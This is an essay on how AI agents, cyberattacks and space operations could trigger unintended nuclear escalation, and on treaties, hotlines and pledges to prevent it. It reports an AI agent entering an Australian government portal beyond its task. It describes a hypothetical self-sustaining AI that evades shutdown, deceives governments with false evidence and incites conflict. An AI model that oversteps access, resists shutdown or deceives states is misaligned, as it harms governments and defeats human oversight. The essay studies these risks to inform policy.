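Australia has already had to respond to a foreign company's agent. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal held data on Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the agent did not reach individuals' medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

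OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it in September through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*) and said the company would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Days later, it revealed that its models had got into another Australian agency (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*).

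Australia treated the breach as a company's wrongdoing, not an American attack. But Australia is an American ally, the company confessed, and Albanese said there was no broader damage to the country's networks. A rival government would have less reason to make that distinction.

Chinese officials know that American technology companies work for the Pentagon and that US Cyber Command enters foreign networks as a matter of policy. If they found an American company's AI agent in a ministry's network during a crisis over Taiwan, they would probably take it for a spy, even if it was only looking for health statistics. Governments usually tolerate spying, but an agent in a power grid or a missile-warning network would be much more alarming, even if its task were just as ordinary.

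The company's explanation might also come too late. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia, while the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan lasted four days. A government that has heard similar denials about "independent" hackers might not believe even a prompt explanation. Each real accident makes it easier for a state to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, which gives its rivals more reason to doubt honest explanations.

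### An AI system as the third party

In all these incidents, a company or public body could switch the agent off. Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, asks what would happen if nobody could. He imagines "self-sovereign" AI that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing, so it can keep running without human help. It would be much harder to shut down than a system confined to a laboratory's data centre. Panda argues that it could become the third party in a catalytic war even without access to nuclear weapons.

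He suggests several ways this might happen. The system could pose as an online analyst with an excellent record and then, in a crisis, publish false evidence that one state had moved its warheads. It could pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border. If two nuclear powers were about to regulate the computers it ran on, it might benefit from a crisis that distracted them. And a state that discovered the system in its networks might assume that its enemy controlled it.

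Panda worries that a reasonably well-aligned AI system pursuing an ordinary goal, such as obtaining more computing power, might provoke states as a side effect. He does not expect such a system to seek nuclear war. Some of his premises are much better supported than others.

| Premise | Support so far |
|---|---|
| AI agents can enter real systems without orders | Strong: several cases in 2026 |
| An AI system can pay for itself and escape shutdown | Partial: tests of some of the necessary skills, but no known case |
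| It would have a reason to set states against each other | Conjecture: in Anthropic's four most serious cases, Claude kept to its set task |
| A state would blame its rival for what the system did | Plausible: attackers have framed other states, but no AI system is known to have done so |
| The crisis would become nuclear | Conjecture: states have usually answered cyberattacks with restraint |

The third premise is the most doubtful. The tests are evidence that Claude pursued its task too far. That could be enough to cause an accident, but it falls well short of a plan to manipulate two governments. Future systems may behave differently, especially if someone deliberately releases one with a harmful goal. The false-analyst scenario also assumes, as Panda acknowledges, that the deceived state isn't using comparable AI to check its sources.

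If such a system existed, deterrence might not work on it. A government that plots a catalytic war has to fear that both its victims will punish it if they find out, but Generous and colleagues point out that an uncontrolled AI may not respond to threats of retaliation, sanctions or prosecution. They accept that such an AI may be unlikely in the near term, whereas Panda considers his scenario a plausible near-term problem.

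Others see more danger in AI that people do control. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could contribute to nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The closest known call fits their argument better than it fits Panda's. In spring 2026, American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An American analyst, not a third party, had produced the report with a language model, as Biddle (2026) notes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

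## Measures to prevent unwanted escalation

A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would not have prevented the plan to intercept the Chinese ship, because a human analyst produced the false report and human commanders acted on it. A rule that analysts must disclose when they have used a language model might have prompted someone to check the claim sooner. Every measure blocks only some routes to escalation. So far, states have been most willing to accept measures that are hard to verify.

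### Leaving nuclear systems alone

Governments could agree not to attack the satellites and networks that nuclear forces share with conventional ones. At an NTI panel in November 2026, Frank Kendall, a former US Secretary of the Air Force, phrased the message to a rival as "Don't touch these because you might start a nuclear war."

There are partial precedents for putting nuclear warning and command systems off limits. From 1972, a series of arms control treaties forbade Washington and Moscow to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Their agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not warning or command systems. In 2021 American and Russian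 officials began discussing whether to put nuclear command networks off limits to cyber operations, according to Wan. Washington suspended its wider arms control talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Critics object that an enemy could use a list of protected systems to choose targets if it did want to start a nuclear war. This matters little for large missile-warning satellites, which rivals already know about and can track. The risk is greater for the relay stations and data centres that carry nuclear orders, because their safety may depend partly on secrecy. The arms control treaties avoided the problem by protecting satellites according to their function, without listing them, but this works only if the other side can tell which satellites qualify.

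A list of protected targets may also imply that attacking anything else is acceptable. Critics raised this objection in June 2021, after President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. If Washington protected 10 of 200 military satellites, a Chinese planner might feel safer attacking the other 190. But in a war, China would probably attack many of those anyway, and both countries would be better off if it spared the 10 whose loss could look like the start of a nuclear strike. The implied permission is more harmful in peacetime, when it could weaken the habit of not attacking satellites at all. A private understanding about a few well-known satellites, with a warning that attacks on others would still bring a response, seems worth that risk.

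Military value is a bigger obstacle to such an agreement than secrecy. If China spared American missile-warning satellites, more of its conventional missiles would be shot down. The United States could also use the protected satellites for more conventional missions. Separate satellites for nuclear forces would remove both problems but cost more. Without separate satellites, a state losing a conventional war would be strongly tempted to break the agreement.

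Compliance with a ban on attacks is easier to check in orbit than in networks. The owner of a protected satellite would notice if it stopped working, though it might not know whether the cause was an attack or a fault. No government can prove that its hackers are not in a rival's command network, and a victim that finds them can't easily tell spies from saboteurs. A clear rule would therefore have to forbid spying on those networks too, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give that up.

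### Hotlines and notice

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. Governments can use hotlines to clear up mistakes about who did something and why, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel could help if an AI agent entered a foreign network without orders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

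Two months later, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

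The channel also depends on companies, because a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI did not discover its agent's June intrusion in Australia until August. Companies would therefore have to report quickly to their own governments before those governments could report quickly to each other. The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message.

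States can give notice of satellite manoeuvres so that others do not mistake an inspection or collision avoidance for an attack. Such notice is relatively easy to verify, because radar and telescopes show whether a satellite moved as its owner said it would. No treaty requires routine notice, but operators sometimes give it. In 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite. Armed forces are less willing to announce their movements, for fear of helping an enemy.

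### An agreement on incidents involving AI

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The original used notification and information sharing to reduce misunderstandings between the two navies, and Horowitz says it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new version would encourage states to share information about deployed AI-enabled systems. If a drone or satellite did something its government had not ordered, the government would have an established way to explain this.

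No state has accepted the proposal. Its main weakness is that a drone steered by software may behave just like one steered by a pilot, so a rival can't check whether an action blamed on a software failure was actually ordered. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

Governments may also fear that explaining how a system failed would reveal what it can do, or help a rival make its own more reliable. Horowitz suggests sharing techniques that improve safety without improving military performance. This would follow the example of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but Horowitz says it remains unclear what the AI equivalent would be.

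Extending older agreements may be easier than negotiating new ones. Wan notes that Norway and Russia updated their incidents-at-sea agreement in 2021 to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to prevent dangerous military activities, including hazardous uses of lasers and interference with command networks. That agreement dealt mainly with forces operating near each other, so it would need new provisions to cover hackers on another continent or satellites in orbit.

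### Mapping escalation before it happens

Wan also wants states to address inadvertent escalation by mapping how a conflict could escalate across domains. They would tell one another how highly they value particular systems, which actions they would find especially alarming and what responses they would consider proportionate. The discussion would cover more than nuclear command systems, since other information also shapes nuclear decisions.

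Wan suggests starting with allies and other like-minded states, through wargames and joint exercises. This would be useful preparation, since allies, and ministries within one government, may disagree about what response an attack on a satellite warrants. But rivals are the most likely to misread each other, and Wan would bring them in only as political conditions improve. A rival might also exaggerate how much it valued a system, which nobody could check, and even an honest assessment could turn out to be wrong.

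The system through which rivals once exchanged such information has also largely disappeared. Wan points to the decline of the Vienna Document, under which European states shared military information, and of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. Wan thinks new limits on weapons are unlikely because nuclear powers want an advantage over their rivals and weaker states see new technology as a way to catch up.

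### Rules for space and cyberspace

The main international rules and pledges differ more in how easily others can check them than in how much they promise.

| Rule or pledge | Who has accepted it | Binding in law | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | All the leading space powers | Yes | Little, without inspections before launch |
| UN resolution on anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | 155 states voted for it | No | A great deal, because sensors see the launch and the debris |
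| UN cyber norms, 2015 | UN members, by consensus | No | The damage, but often not the culprit |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | China and the United States | No | Almost nothing |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, 2026 | China and the United States, according to Bessent | No | Almost nothing |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in 2026 | Still a British proposal | Undecided | Developers' safety work, if they admit independent experts |

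The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit addresses the pressure for early use that Paul Dean of NTI described. Russia is a party to the treaty but blocked the Security Council from reaffirming the ban. NTI proposes that the United States and China lead a campaign to reaffirm the treaty, while governments develop ways to verify that launches carry no nuclear devices. Inspectors with radiation detectors might be able to check this at a launch site, but the host country would have to let foreigners near some of its most secret satellites.

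The 2022 UN General Assembly resolution called on states not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It addresses debris and, less directly, the development of the weapons. Of the four states that have carried out such tests, the United States voted for the resolution, China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution doesn't forbid owning the missiles or using them in war, and it doesn't cover jamming, lasers or satellites that attack other satellites. China and Russia have long promoted a treaty against placing any weapons in space. The United States rejects it because it would be hard to verify and would not cover Chinese and Russian ground-based missiles.

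Under the UN's eleven cyber norms, states should not, among other things, damage critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms did not prevent it, but they give victims an agreed standard to cite when they accuse someone. The norm on attacks from a state's territory applies only when the government knows about them, and a government may not know that a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign network.

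### Pledges of human control

In a 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, observes that the paper does not mention AI. A draft of the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy contained a similar promise, but the final version left out nuclear weapons altogether. According to Horowitz, sixty countries have endorsed that declaration. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

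These pledges address the risk that a false alarm sets off an automated launch. Horowitz thinks the states most tempted to automate are those unsure they could retaliate after an attack, and that they may be the least willing to make such a pledge.

Shanahan, a retired American general who led Project Maven, considers automated nuclear launch one of the easier dangers to understand and prohibit. AI used elsewhere that shapes what leaders believe is a harder problem. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other sensors and networks feed into them. A president might personally decide whether to launch without knowing that a language model had helped write the intelligence assessment. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A state could adopt this rule unilaterally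 and enforce it through its own auditors.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", a commitment that extends beyond nuclear weapons (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). According to Chinese accounts of the meeting, the two sides also promised more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026) and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

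How well the understanding limits escalation across domains depends largely on the word "major". The side that built an automatic system may not consider jamming a satellite or disabling a foreign server a major operation, but the victim may see it as the start of a war. "Involved" is equally vague, since it could mean an hour of scrutiny or one officer approving a hundred targets. The understanding would be more useful if the two governments specified which automated actions they meant, starting with attacks on satellites and missile-warning networks.

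### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

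The compact could make AI agents less likely to enter foreign systems without orders, and quick reporting would give the United States and China information to share through their channel. But the announcement does not mention nuclear weapons or satellites, and the compact's duties fall mainly on developers, not armed forces. Its checks would therefore miss military systems unless governments gave the experts access. The compact's reach is also limited because Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel are not G20 members.

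### Protection or retaliation

Owners can protect a target without a rival's agreement and can test the protection themselves. Backups and spare capacity reduce the harm from an attack on a data centre, so the government is under less pressure to respond with force. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes this approach. It would bring data centres under tougher security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

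Protection costs money even if no one attacks. An air-defence battery that guards a data centre can't also guard a distant power station. Dispersing or hiding data centres may alarm a rival. Satellites are easier to replace than they used to be. In September 2023 the US Space Force launched one 27 hours after giving the order, but only because the satellite and a rocket were ready. Replacements would help much less after a nuclear explosion in orbit.

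Emily Harding argues in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written after Iran's strikes on Amazon, that companies can't carry this burden alone. Harding wants the US government to share more intelligence with them, since what they get now often lacks detail or arrives late, and to consider acting as a backup insurer against acts of war. Insurance would help companies recover, but it might encourage them to keep building in dangerous places.

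Harding's main proposal is deterrence by punishment. Washington would declare that it regards an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without specifying which companies. It would respond with "decisive force" the first time an attacker tested this policy. The argument is that an attacker who now expects sanctions or a repair bill would have to expect bombing, and so might not attack data centres.

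A firm threat also makes it harder for the government that issues it to hold back, because backing down would make its other threats less believable. Suppose that, without a threat, a rival has a 30 per cent chance of attacking an American data centre, and Washington has a 20 per cent chance of responding with force if it does. The chance of a military clash is then 6 per cent. If a public threat cut the chance of an attack to 10 per cent but raised the chance of a forceful response to 90 per cent, the chance of a clash would rise to 9 per cent. With a forceful response that likely, the threat would make a clash less likely only if it reduced the chance of an attack below about 6.7 per cent.

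A US threat to answer attacks on data centres with decisive force would have been unlikely to deter Iran in March 2026, since the United States was already bombing it. It was also unclear whether Iran had aimed at the Bahraini data centre, and a president committed to decisive force would have had little room to wait for an answer. The threat would also have to cover many sites. On 11 March an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards listed 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all facilities of American companies. On the same day, according to CSIS, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's armed forces. If attacking a data centre amounts to attacking the country it belongs to, Iran could claim the same right to retaliate.

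A government can threaten retaliation without promising it. NATO says a serious cyberattack or an attack in space could lead it to invoke its mutual-defence clause, but that its members would decide case by case. An attacker may be more willing to test such a threat. But because NATO had not promised to retaliate, Albania could respond to Iran's 2022 cyberattack without asking its allies to fight.
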